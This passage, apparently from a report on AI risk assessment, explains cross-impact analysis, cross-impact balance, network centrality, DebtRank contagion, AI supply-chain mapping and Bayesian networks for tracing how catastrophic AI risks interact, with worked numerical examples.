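Much of that evidence would have to come from incidents and near misses, which companies have reasons not to disclose. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, report that AI risks can accumulate, interact and amplify one another, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Of the 24 countries they assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

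## Cross-impact analysis

Several of the links between cyber capability, biosecurity and power concentration could raise a risk or lower it, and a change in any one of the three can feed back to it through the others. Even with only three risks, the combined effect is hard to work out by intuition. *Cross-impact analysis* is a family of methods for working it out systematically. Analysts ask experts how each event or condition affects each of the others, enter the answers in a square table called a *cross-impact matrix*, and compute the combined effect.

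The original version of cross-impact analysis uses probabilities, so it could in principle supply the joint probabilities missing from the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues. A later version, *cross-impact balance*, scores the influences between conditions with small whole numbers instead of probabilities and finds the combinations in which the conditions support one another.

### From a card game to a computer program

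The method began as a game called *Future*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. The company gave away copies to mark its centenary. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) explains that each card described a future event and gave its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events.

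In 1968, Gordon and Hayward programmed a computer to play in much the same way. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, describes their procedure:

1. List the events, and estimate an initial probability and a date for each.
2. For each event, judge whether it would make each other event more or less likely, how strongly, and after what delay.
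3. Pick an event and use a random number to decide whether it happens. If it does, adjust the probabilities of the events still undecided.
4. Continue until every event is decided. This completes one run.
5. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times. The share of runs in which an event happens is its revised probability.

Gordon and Hayward tried cross-impact analysis on a past decision, the deployment of the US Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. They made all the estimates themselves. Among future ways to travel, fast underground trains gained the most from the interactions. To test a policy, they raised an event's initial probability, as if someone had invested in it, and ran the program again.

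Gordon and Hayward's arithmetic had a flaw that would matter for AI catastrophes, which often start with low probabilities. They adjusted a probability P with a formula equivalent to P + s × P × (1 − P), where s runs from −1 (strongly inhibiting) to +1 (strongly enhancing). An event that starts at 20% therefore can't rise above 36% in one step (0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80), however decisive the other event is. Selwyn Enzer, an early critic, instead multiplied the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises an event from 20% to 83%.

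Enzer also objected that the original program didn't adjust the probabilities of other events when an event failed to occur. If an attack would make a power grab more likely, learning that no attack has happened should make a power grab somewhat less likely.

### What the runs add

Gordon's 1994 version includes both corrections. Suppose experts accept the Delphi survey's figures of 21% for a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks and 18% for one from power concentration. They also judge that the first catastrophe would raise the chance of the second to 30%, which roughly doubles its odds, from 0.22 to 0.43. For the overall chance of the second to remain 18%, its chance without the first must be 14.8%.

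In 10,000 runs, the attack happens about 2,100 times, and the power catastrophe follows in 630 of those. The power catastrophe also happens in 1,170 of the other 7,900 runs, for a total of 1,800, or 18%. Both catastrophes happen in 6.3% of runs.

Two events don't require the program, because multiplying 0.21 by 0.30 gives the same 6.3%. The program is useful when there are many events and the effects form chains. If attacks make power concentration more likely, and power concentration makes a biological disaster more likely, the runs will include an effect of attacks on the likelihood of a biological disaster that nobody entered directly.

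The output still needs careful interpretation, as Gordon's chemical industry example shows. Experts put the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 20%, rising to 40% if governments intervened more in innovation. But when Gordon made intervention certain and reran the matrix, the chance rose only to 29%. This is probably because the program processes events in random order. In about half the runs, it determines whether returns decline before it gets to intervention, so it uses the original 20%. The average of 20% and 40% is 30%, close to Gordon's result. The probabilities of the other events in his test also moved about half as far as the experts had estimated.

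A planner who relied on the 29% would therefore see only half the effect. Gordon and Hayward partly avoided this in 1968 by marking events that had to come before others and testing those first. In an AI matrix, the same precaution would be to test the theft of a model before the misuse that depends on it.

### What the experts think they are answering

Gordon explains that an initial probability can mean two things. In some studies, experts assume that none of the other events has happened, and the runs then add the interactions. In others, experts already have the other events in mind, so the matrix mainly serves to check whether their estimates are consistent. Confusing the two changes the result. If the chance of a power catastrophe is 18% without an attack and 30% with one, the overall chance is 20.5%, not 18%.

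The Delphi survey's experts seem to have differed on this, so a company couldn't simply copy the survey's averages into a matrix.

The conditional question is ambiguous too. Schindler quotes two critics, Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that people asked for the probability of B if A occurred often took this to mean that A occurred *first*. In ordinary probability theory the order of events doesn't matter. An answer in one direction determines the answer in the other, so analysts could derive half the matrix from the other half, as two other critics, Jackson and Lawton, pointed out.

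That shortcut doesn't work if the experts have a sequence in mind. A cyberattack that leads to a seizure of power differs from a seizure of power that leads to a cyberattack, and an expert can reasonably give the two unrelated probabilities. A check that assumes ordinary conditional probabilities would wrongly report a contradiction. Analysts who want to know which risk affects which have to specify the order in the question and ask about both orders.

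### A proposal for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They suggest using cross-impact analysis as follows:

1. Choose an important issue and list the events that could contribute to it.
2. Put every event on both axes of a matrix.
3. Ask experts how likely each event is within a set period, both independently and if each of the others happens. They can answer with probabilities or on a scale such as −3 to +3.
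4. Use software to check that the answers are consistent, and draw a map of the stronger and weaker relations.
5. Generate likely scenarios.
6. Change individual inputs to find out which events have the most influence.

Their example is competition between AI companies. The events might include a rival releasing a model, an existing company seeking new funding, and someone founding a new company. A developer could then test how its own decision to release a model would affect the other events.

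Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" the use of cross-impact analysis, but "strongly recommend" Delphi studies and risk taxonomies. Cross-impact analysis is complicated and can take several months, and they found no empirical studies of its accuracy. They advise companies to reserve it for major decisions, such as deploying a new model, to start with their own staff and existing software, and to ask for probabilities where possible.

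A taxonomy can complement cross-impact analysis by supplying the events for the matrix, though Gordon warns that any influence left out of the set of events will be missing from the results.

Koessler and Schuett note that simulated runs concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. This is especially a problem for catastrophic risks. If the five leading catastrophes in the Delphi survey were independent, they would all happen together about 0.02% of the time, and a study of 1,000 runs would probably not produce that outcome. More runs would solve this problem with little extra computation, but they wouldn't help if the experts had underestimated the links that make several disasters happen at once.

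Koessler and Schuett also say that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, unlike causal mapping, which diagrams causes and consequences. But testing a decision in the matrix treats these correlations as causal effects. If weak regulation is a common cause of cyberattacks and power concentration, a run in which the company prevents the attacks will show less power concentration even if the attacks don't contribute to it. Adding weak regulation to the matrix as an event helps only if the experts then exclude its influence from their answers about the other two.

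The method has been used on AI at least once. Koessler and Schuett cite work by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, on how AI might develop around the world. By their account, the study arrived at four clusters of possible futures:

- slow progress and decentralised spread of AI, while countries turn protectionist and isolated
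- moderate progress among several leading powers, with influence passing from nation states to the leading AI companies
- moderate progress, with many less capable systems spread across the economy
- fast, centralised progress that begins in a non-Western country

Kilian and colleagues found that each cluster implies different risks. This is useful for thinking about common causes, because the speed and centralisation of AI development could change many risks at once. It is less useful for working out whether one of those risks then causes another.

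### Combinations that support themselves

Some critics of cross-impact analysis argued that expert judgement is too rough a basis for complex calculations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance in 2001, partly in response to such problems, and published it in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the method and its mathematics.

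Analysts choose the factors that matter and give each one a few possible *states*, such as low, medium and high. Experts then fill in a table, scoring how much each state of one factor (the row) promotes or hinders each state of another (the column), usually from −3 to +3. A *combination* consists of one state from each factor. To test a combination, the analyst adds up each column across the rows for the chosen states to get a total score for each state.

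A combination is *consistent* if each factor's chosen state scores at least as high as that factor's other states. The score measures how well the rest of the combination supports a state.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. Their opinions are linked through the rest of the group, which would be easy to miss when looking at one pair at a time.

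### Three AI risks in a cross-impact balance

The following example has invented scores. It uses three factors with two states each:

- *Attack capability* is contained (C1) or widespread (C2).
- *Control of AI* is dispersed (P1) or concentrated (P2).
- *Biosecurity safeguards* are strong (B1) or weak (B2).

The table gives the effect of each condition on the more worrying state of the other factors. The effect on the less worrying state is the same number with the opposite sign.

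| If this holds | Attacks widespread (C2) | Control concentrated (P2) | Safeguards weak (B2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: attacks contained | – | −1 | −1 |
| C2: attacks widespread | – | +2 | +2 |
| P1: control dispersed | −1 | – | −1 |
| P2: control concentrated | +1 | – | +1 |
| B1: safeguards strong | 0 | −1 | – |
| B2: safeguards weak | 0 | +1 | – |

Take the combination C2-P2-B1, with widespread attacks, concentrated control and strong safeguards. The total for weak safeguards is +3, which is +2 from the attacks and +1 from concentrated control. Strong safeguards score −3, so weak ones outscore them and the combination is inconsistent. The same sums for all eight combinations give this result:

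| Combination | Total for C2 | Total for P2 | Total for B2 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1-P1-B1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | Yes |
| C1-P1-B2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | No, B is outscored |
| C1-P2-B1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | No, C and P are outscored |
| C1-P2-B2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | No, C is outscored |
| C2-P1-B1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | No, all three are outscored |
| C2-P1-B2 | −1 | +3 | +1 | No, C and P are outscored |
| C2-P2-B1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | No, B is outscored |
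| C2-P2-B2 | +1 | +3 | +3 | Yes |

Only the best and worst combinations remain. In the worst one, widespread attacks and concentrated control reinforce each other, and both weaken the safeguards. The 1968 program can't properly represent this feedback because it determines each event's outcome only once.

An analyst can also start from an inconsistent combination and repeatedly move each factor whose current state is outscored to its best-supported state, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls *succession*. From C1-P2-B2, concentrated control pushes attacks from contained to widespread, which produces the worst combination in one step. If tied factors stay as they are, six of the eight starting points (including the worst combination itself) lead to the worst combination and two lead to the best.

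Nothing in the method makes the eight starting points equally likely, so this does not imply a 75% chance of the worst outcome. The count also depends on the rule for moving from one combination to the next. If only the most badly outscored factor changes at each step, or several when they tie, the split becomes five to three. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes using such counts to pick the most probable path through several periods. Zhao acknowledges that the counts vary with the rule, and that in a symmetrical matrix the extremely good and extremely bad combinations can have equal counts, so the path might jump from one to the other.

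*Reversing one score*

It is unclear whether concentrated control spreads attacks or contains them. Suppose the experts decide that it contains them, score the effect of P2 on widespread attacks as −1 and that of P1 as +1, and change nothing else.

The two combinations that were consistent earlier no longer are. Dispersed control pushes attacks to spread, which rules out the best combination, and concentrated control contains them, which rules out the worst. The only consistent combination is now C1-P2-B2, with contained attacks, concentrated control and weak safeguards. It is consistent only because of ties. The influences on control cancel out (−1 + 1 = 0), and so do those on safeguards.

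| Assumed effect of concentrated control on attacks | Consistent combinations |
|---|---|
| Spreads them | C1-P1-B1 and C2-P2-B2 |
| None | C1-P1-B1, C1-P2-B2 and C2-P2-B2 |
| Contains them | C1-P2-B2 |

No combination appears in all three rows. In the last case, every combination would become inconsistent if contained attacks reduced the concentration of control by 2 points instead of 1.

The exercise still has some use, because five of the eight combinations fail in every row and the experts could rule them out without settling their disagreement about control. That conclusion depends on the remaining scores, some of which are also debatable. For example, widespread attacks concentrate control in the matrix, but a theft that put a restricted model into many hands would disperse it.

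### Simulated experts and random shocks

Recruiting experts to fill in a large matrix is slow and expensive. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a language model instead, in a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated all five experts, each with a different speciality, who debated each item and had to agree on an answer.

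The simulated panel chose 15 factors, including climate policy, renewable energy and the role of hydrogen, and gave each three states. The states can be combined in more than 14 million ways. There are 210 directed pairs of factors with nine scores each, or 1,890 scores in total, and the panel rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A computer then generated 10,000 pathways in five-year steps, drawing the scores at random around the panel's answers, with a wider spread where confidence was low.

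Ross and Ross added two kinds of shock to test how well the results held up. *Structural shocks* change the influence scores to test whether a result depends on their exact values. *Dynamic shocks* disturb the totals as the system moves from state to state, without changing the matrix, and part of each disturbance carries over into the next period.

More and more pathways became compatible with net-zero emissions by 2050, and strict climate policy tended to occur with high use of renewable energy. A panel of ten simulated stakeholders then chose one pathway, under instructions that favoured reaching net zero. In that pathway, climate policy becomes stricter in 2045 because of a random draw rather than the influence of other factors. Someone who read only the finished story might easily mistake this change for a prediction about politics.

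The study shows that the process works from start to finish, and its transcripts run to over 250,000 words, so critics can inspect the reasoning behind each score. It doesn't show that human experts would have given similar scores. All five simulated experts come from one model and may share its mistakes, which discussion among them won't remove. Ross and Ross mention using several models as an alternative. When the risks being scored are AI risks, a company that used its own model would also be relying on its product to judge that product's dangers.

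Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, used the same energy data to separate different reasons for surprising results. There were four kinds of test, with 500 runs for each setting:

- one unusually strong shock in 2030
- alternative versions of the matrix, each with its own level of shocks
- uncertain influence scores, with the uncertainty growing over time
- ordinary random shocks only

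High emissions in 2050 were rare or absent in most of the tests. When the influence scores were uncertain, 14 of 500 runs (2.8%) ended in high emissions. A planner with one best-guess matrix could have missed that outcome. The same could happen with a matrix of AI risks whose links are less well understood than those in an energy system.

Ross cautions that the 2.8% is a share of simulated runs, which nobody has checked against real outcomes. The tests also differ from one another in several ways, so the gaps between their results don't measure the effect of any single cause. In the test with a strong shock in 2030, an average of 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent state, partly because Ross limited how many steps the system could take to settle.

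### How many judgements, and of what kind

Most cross-impact studies use between 10 and 40 events, so the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy, with 552 links between them, are within the normal range. Gordon complains that a matrix of 40 events needs 1,560 judgements and that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." With two states per risk, cross-impact balance would need 2,208 scores for the MIT taxonomy, or 1,104 if each pair of opposite states gets opposite scores, as in the example above.

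Analysts can reduce the work by splitting the factors into groups, analysing each group separately and then joining the results. Zhao describes two versions of cross-impact balance that do this. Splitting 24 risks into three groups of eight would reduce the number of links from 552 to 168, not counting the shared factors needed to join the groups. But factors in separate groups can't affect each other directly. If analysts used a taxonomy's categories as their groups, they would leave out the links that critics say the categories hide.

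*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a lighter approach than a full matrix. When assessors come across a meaningful interaction, they add it to their log as a new risk scenario and record how it could enable or amplify harm. This takes far less time and suits a team that already has a few links in mind. But the log includes only interactions that someone has thought of, without a matrix's blank cells to prompt assessors to consider others.

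Even a complete matrix covers only pairs. A stolen AI model raises biological risk only if the model is good at biology and the thief can get around its safeguards, and pairwise scores can't represent that condition. Gordon accepts that groups of three or more may be important in the real world, but says that including them would make the questions far more complicated. Analysts can manage a few extra rules for the exceptions they know about. In the German study, for example, the program added a point to the effect of permits on building the electricity grid when public acceptance was high and permits were fast.

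Severity is also hard to represent. The 1968 method changes only the probability of an event, so it misses cases where one risk makes another worse without making it more likely. Cross-impact balance can handle some of these cases by giving a factor states such as "minor attacks" and "severe attacks", but analysts then have to assign more scores.

### Contested scores and untested results

The reversed score in the example is a serious problem for anyone who wants one answer from a matrix. The best response is to treat disputed scores as uncertain. Under Ross and Ross's scheme, experts could score the effect of concentrated control on attacks at +1 with the lowest confidence. If the draws followed a bell curve, about a quarter would be negative. The analyst could then report which combinations survive under most draws and which depend on the disputed score.

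Sampling works less well when experts disagree about values or definitions. If they mean different things by "concentrated control", they are scoring different effects, but the spread in their scores will look like uncertainty about one effect. Sampling also can't correct a matrix whose scores rest on a wrong assumption that all the experts share.

Ross also cites Salo and colleagues (2022), who study risk assessment and criticise versions of cross-impact analysis that don't use probabilities. They argue that the results may understate risk and that the consistency rule can leave very few combinations or none. Both problems are visible in the small example. The rule excludes a disastrous combination that is slightly inconsistent, although it might still happen and last long enough to do great harm. For catastrophic risks, analysts should therefore keep slightly inconsistent combinations too,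 which is easy with Weimer-Jehle's method because it measures how inconsistent each combination is.

The lack of validation is a harder objection to answer. Gordon wrote in 1994 that nobody had proved conditional probabilities to be more accurate than ordinary estimates, and almost 30 years later Koessler and Schuett still found no empirical studies of the method's accuracy. The Minuteman study doesn't validate the method, because Gordon and Hayward made the estimates themselves, about a decision that had already been made. Ross warns that treating simulated pathways as a validated model "overstates what the scaffold can bear".

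Gordon defends the method by arguing that filling in the matrix is valuable in itself. When two answers contradict each other, the experts have to work out which one is wrong, and they learn something about how the events are related. That is a good reason to hold the discussion, but a company would need a stronger one to delay a model's release because of a computed number.

Some tests would be fairly easy to run, because the events that Koessler and Schuett suggest, such as model releases and funding rounds, often happen within months. A company could record its experts' conditional forecasts, wait to see which conditions came true, and compare those forecasts with simple estimates that ignored the interactions. Good results would be encouraging only for ordinary business events, since experts who correctly predict how a rival will respond to a product launch can still be badly wrong about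 how a cyberattack would affect the chance of a pandemic.

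## Network methods for tracing how risks spread

Cross-impact analysis uses a table of pairs. *Network methods* represent similar information as points joined by links and trace an effect from one point to the next. They suit questions such as whether an attack on an AI company could harm a hospital that has never dealt with that company.

People use "network" for two different kinds of map. In an opinion map, the points are risks, and a link means that people believe one risk leads to another. In a dependency map, the points are organisations or systems, and a link means that one relies on another, for instance by renting computing power from it. The two can look identical, but a contract between a hospital and its software supplier exists whether or not anyone has thought about it. A link in an opinion map is only as accurate as the opinions behind it. Surveying ten times as many people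 would measure those opinions more precisely, but they might still be wrong.

### A map of what people think leads to what

The best-known opinion map of this kind appears in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. In August and September 2025, the Forum surveyed people in business, government, universities and other organisations about 33 global risks. It showed each respondent 10 of the risks, chosen at random, and asked them to name up to five others that each one was likely to trigger. On the map, the weight of a link depends on how often respondents named one risk as a consequence of another, and the size of a risk's point depends on all its links in both directions.

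In this part of the survey, 934 people matched at least one risk with a consequence. Each person saw only 10 of the 33 risks, so at most about 283 people would have considered a typical risk (934 × 10 ÷ 33). Together, the answers had to cover 1,056 possible links (33 × 32).

To keep the map readable, the Forum leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. This removes a lot of noise, because someone choosing five consequences at random would pick any particular one about 16% of the time. But it also removes links that only specialists know about. If 30 biosecurity experts among the 283 respondents identified a link that everyone else missed, it would reach only 11% and be left out.

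The question also limits what the map can show. Respondents said what a risk would trigger, but not how likely or severe the result would be. The map can therefore show one risk enabling another, and feedback where respondents named a link in both directions. It cannot show one risk making another worse without making it more likely, or a remedy that reduces one risk and raises another.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* represents AI as a single point, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". It lists misinformation and cyber insecurity among the risks most closely associated with AI. AI ranks third among the consequences of trouble with other frontier technologies, such as quantum computing, behind cyber insecurity and misinformation. In the severity ratings, AI ranks 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk, and its average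 score increases from 3.50 to 5.28 out of 7.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over the two-year horizon partly because respondents see it as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If so, the points in the network overlap, and the link between AI and misinformation partly connects a risk to itself.

Cyber insecurity, biological and other weapons, and the concentration of strategic resources and technologies each have their own node in the network, but none is specific to AI. A company studying how AI-assisted hacking affects AI-assisted biology would find only links between these broader risks.

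### Why a central risk need not be a cause

Analysts often look for the most central points in a network, hoping these are the best places to intervene. The simplest measure is *degree centrality*, which counts a point's links. *Betweenness centrality* measures how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others, so it identifies points that connect different parts of the network.

A risk can have few links but high betweenness. For example, a network might have two groups of four risks, with every risk linked to the others in its group. A ninth risk, the theft of an AI model, links to one member of each group and is the only connection between them. Theft has only two links, fewer than any other risk, but it has the highest betweenness because all 16 of the shortest paths from one group to the other run through it.

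Neither measure establishes that a point causes anything. The *Global Risks Report 2026* reports that respondents made inequality the most interconnected risk for the second year running, closely followed by economic downturn. But the Forum's count combines both directions, so a risk named 500 times as a consequence and 100 times as a trigger would score the same as a risk with those numbers reversed. Governments could sensibly treat the second risk as a source of trouble, while the first might be mostly a symptom, and reducing it might leave the underlying causes in place.

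The World Economic Forum calls inequality a "transmission mechanism", arguing that AI displaces workers, job losses increase inequality and inequality increases polarisation. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but combining survey answers doesn't test it. The respondents who linked unemployment to inequality may not be the ones who linked inequality to polarisation, and they may have meant different things by "inequality".

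Betweenness is also limited as a guide to risk because it counts only the shortest paths, and problems can spread along longer ones. A long chain of strong links can matter more than a short chain of weak ones.

### Ranking risks by who raised them

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia use centrality differently in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (September 2026). People who start a risk workshop with a blank sheet of paper tend to list familiar worries such as privacy. To help them, the researchers built a network of simulated stakeholders, each played by a language model, and ranked risks by the network position of the stakeholders who raised them.

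The system began with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. Each simulated stakeholder recommended others who would be affected by the AI product or could influence it, and these recommended more, with each recommendation forming a link in the network. Each stakeholder then read the risks raised by those before it in the network and added its own. The system scored each risk by adding up the centrality of everyone who had contributed it.

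Zhou and colleagues tried this on AI companion chatbots. They compared several arrangements, including a hierarchy, a random network and a *small-world* network, which has tight clusters joined by a few long-distance links. Their benchmark was a set of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners listed in eight workshops. Five outside experts had rated these risks for novelty, plausibility and other qualities.

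The small-world network's risks were rated the most novel. With degree centrality, they averaged 3.18 out of 5, against 3.05 for the random network and 2.95 for the hierarchy. Ranking by betweenness raised the small-world average to 3.48, about 1.1 points above a language model working alone and 0.5 above a group of models with no network. The risk rated most novel, relying too much on the chatbot, came from a simulated parent who connected home life and the technical world, while the one rated least novel, incompatibility with existing infrastructure, came from a simulated product manager.

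The novelty scores need careful interpretation because Zhou and colleagues counted only the system's risks that matched those from practitioners. A danger that no practitioner had thought of could therefore receive no credit, although finding such dangers is the main reason to build the system. Overreliance, the parent's highly rated contribution, is also already in the MIT taxonomy.

A second experiment comes closer to studying interactions. Zhou and colleagues gave 11 teams of young chatbot users, 40 people in all, a starting list of risks. Five teams got a list from the practitioners and six got one from the simulated network. The teams then repeatedly asked "If this occurs, what happens next?" and recorded three layers of consequences.

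| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Consequences of those | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole gain came from the later layers, where one harm leads to another. This is encouraging for the use of workshops to uncover interactions, but there were so few teams that one or two talkative ones could account for much of the difference. The comparison also counts risks, and a longer list isn't necessarily better.

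The method is for generating ideas, and its makers warn against giving regulators its output in place of evidence from real stakeholders. Its links connect simulated people, so a risk's score depends on who mentioned it, not on how it would affect other risks. The system also deletes links until no loops remain, so two stakeholders can't keep responding to each other.

### How distress spreads between organisations

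Economists have studied dependency maps for much longer, because banks lend to one another. If one bank fails, its lenders lose money, and some of them may fail too. The simplest *contagion models* pass on losses only when a bank fails. DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, passes them on earlier, since a bank that has lost half its capital is already less likely to repay its lenders.

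DebtRank gives each party a level of distress from 0 (healthy) to 1 (failed). At each step, the level changes as follows:

> A's new distress = A's old distress + the sum, over every newly distressed party B, of (A's exposure to B × B's distress)

The result can't go above 1. In finance, A's exposure to B is the share of its capital that A would lose if B failed completely. In the original version, each party passes on its distress only once, so the model doesn't count the same loss repeatedly as it travels around a loop.

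The rule can be adapted to AI by defining exposure as the share of an organisation's work that would stop if its supplier failed. Suppose a software company, a bank and a hospital all use the same AI provider, and the bank and hospital also use the software company's products. A cyberattack knocks out half the provider's service, so the provider's distress is 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

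| | Exposure to AI provider | Exposure to software company | Distress after step 1 | Distress after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 0.80 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bank | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Hospital | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In step 1, each organisation's distress is its exposure to the provider times 0.5. In step 2, the software company's distress spreads to its dependents, raising the hospital's distress by 0.20 (0.50 × 0.40) and the bank's by 0.10 (0.25 × 0.40). The process then ends because no organisation in the example depends on the bank or the hospital.

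The hospital ends up worse off than the bank, even though it depends least on the AI provider directly and would look like the safest of the three to a manager who considered only direct suppliers. The indirect links raise total distress from 0.65 to 0.95. A manager could also see from these links, but not from the direct figures, that the hospital would benefit from a backup for the software company's product.

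The example also connects cyber risk to power concentration. Suppose each organisation used a different provider, and the same attack hit only one provider. The total distress would be 0.70 if it hit the software company's provider, 0.15 if it hit the bank's and 0.10 if it hit the hospital's. These add up to 0.95, the total when all three share one provider. So if every provider is equally likely to be attacked, sharing one doesn't change the average damage, but it puts all the damage into a single event. Whether that is worse depends on how well the three organisations could cope if all were hit at once, and on whether one large provider would defend itself better than three small ones.

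DebtRank suits some AI failures better than others. When exposures are below 1, trouble shrinks at each link, which is realistic for lost income or a partial outage. A hidden flaw in a model doesn't shrink, because every product built on the model can inherit the whole flaw. Organisations can also respond to AI failures. A hospital may be able to switch to another AI provider within days, whereas a bank can't undo a bad loan after the borrower fails.

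### Mapping who supplies whom

To run a model like this on the real AI industry, analysts would first need to know who depends on whom. In November 2026, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues made the largest attempt to map these dependencies, in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 developers and distributors of AI models and, for each month since November 2022, searched Google for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who was connected to whom, how, and in which direction.

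After cleaning, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, each standing for one type of relationship between two organisations in one month. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full and found one error, where the model had labelled a deal as proposed when it had gone ahead. They couldn't check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

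The most important organisation depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it counts | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Links of any kind | Google |
| Betweenness | Shortest paths that pass through the organisation | Google |
| PageRank | Links, with more weight for those from influential organisations | OpenAI |
| Two-step reach | Organisations downstream, directly or through one other | Nvidia |
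| SpringRank | How far up the chain of supply the organisation sits | TSMC |

The last row is probably the most useful for tracing how failures spread. TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, and it isn't among the 15 best-connected organisations. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues also divided the network into clusters and counted each organisation's neighbours in other clusters. For computing hardware, Nvidia led with 165, while TSMC came eighth with 27. But Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips, so a long stoppage at TSMC would also affect Nvidia's customers, whom a count of immediate neighbours leaves out.

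The top 10% of companies account for about 80% of the relationships between companies. In computing hardware, 740 companies take part, but the relationships are as concentrated as if 18 companies held equal shares of them. For AI models, 1,204 companies take part, and the relationships are as concentrated as if 28 companies held equal shares.

Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, and two of their measures support this, including the share held by the top 10%. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which by their own definition means a more even distribution. The trend in concentration is therefore less clear than its current level.

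Some of the links form loops. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If OpenAI couldn't pay, the loss could spread to other companies in the loop. A contagion model could estimate how far, but it would need data on how large each commitment is compared with what the company could afford to lose.

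The dataset doesn't supply this. A link's weight reflects how many relationships were reported and in how many months, so a vital contract that made the news once counts for less than a minor partnership with a monthly press release. Sources that give amounts can disagree. In February 2026, some reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion. About 80% of the monthly links are each based on a single document.

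The researchers acknowledge that their search method also affects the rankings. The 15 best-connected organisations are all among the 36 they searched for by name. Google and Microsoft would surely rank high in any survey of the industry, but a supplier that nobody searched for could be just as critical and hardly appear.

### A common cause in a Bayesian network

Dependency maps are good at tracing a failure from one organisation to the next. They are less suited to conditions such as weak regulation, which can raise several risks without any company passing a failure to another. For such conditions, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published in December 2025, recommends Bayesian networks. In a Bayesian network, the points are events or conditions, arrows run from causes to effects, and each point has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The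 paper's example connects misaligned AI, insufficient testing and deliberate attacks to a harmful outcome.

The following example uses invented numbers, chosen to match the Delphi survey's estimates of a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks and an 18% chance of one from power concentration. The driver, a race in which leading developers abandon most of their safety testing, has a 30% chance of happening and makes both catastrophes much more likely.

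| | With the race (30%) | Without it (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons catastrophe | 50% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Power catastrophe | 46% | 6% | 18% |
| Both | 23% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average. For weapons, it is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.086, or 21%. The network has no arrow between the two catastrophes, so they are independent once we know whether the race happened. The chance of both is 23% with the race (0.50 × 0.46) and 0.5% without it (0.086 × 0.06), for a weighted average of 7.3%.

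Multiplying the overall probabilities gives 3.8%. The true joint probability in the example is almost twice as high, although neither catastrophe contributes to the other.

Analysts can also use the network to update their estimates when they learn something new. If a weapons catastrophe happened, the probability that a race was under way would rise from 30% to 71% (0.15 ÷ 0.21), and the probability of a power catastrophe would rise from 18% to about 35%. If investigators then established that there had been no race, the probability of a power catastrophe would fall to 6%.

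Planners could use the network to compare remedies. Preventing every weapons catastrophe would leave the chance of a power catastrophe at 18%. Halving the chance of a race would cut the chance of a weapons catastrophe to about 15%, the chance of a power catastrophe to 12%, and the chance of both from 7.3% to 3.9%.

These conclusions depend on where the arrows go. In another network with no race, a weapons catastrophe could directly raise the chance of a power catastrophe from 14% to 35%. The overall figures would still be 21%, 18% and 7.3%, but preventing weapons catastrophes would now reduce the chance of a power catastrophe to 14%. Data on how often each catastrophe occurs, and how often both do, couldn't distinguish the two networks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* acknowledges that the causal structure is a strong assumption and can be hard to validate fully.

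Unlike a cross-impact matrix, a Bayesian network can represent combinations of causes, such as a stolen model that raises biological risk only if its safeguards also fail. But experts have to answer more questions to build one, because an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities and an event with ten needs 1,024.

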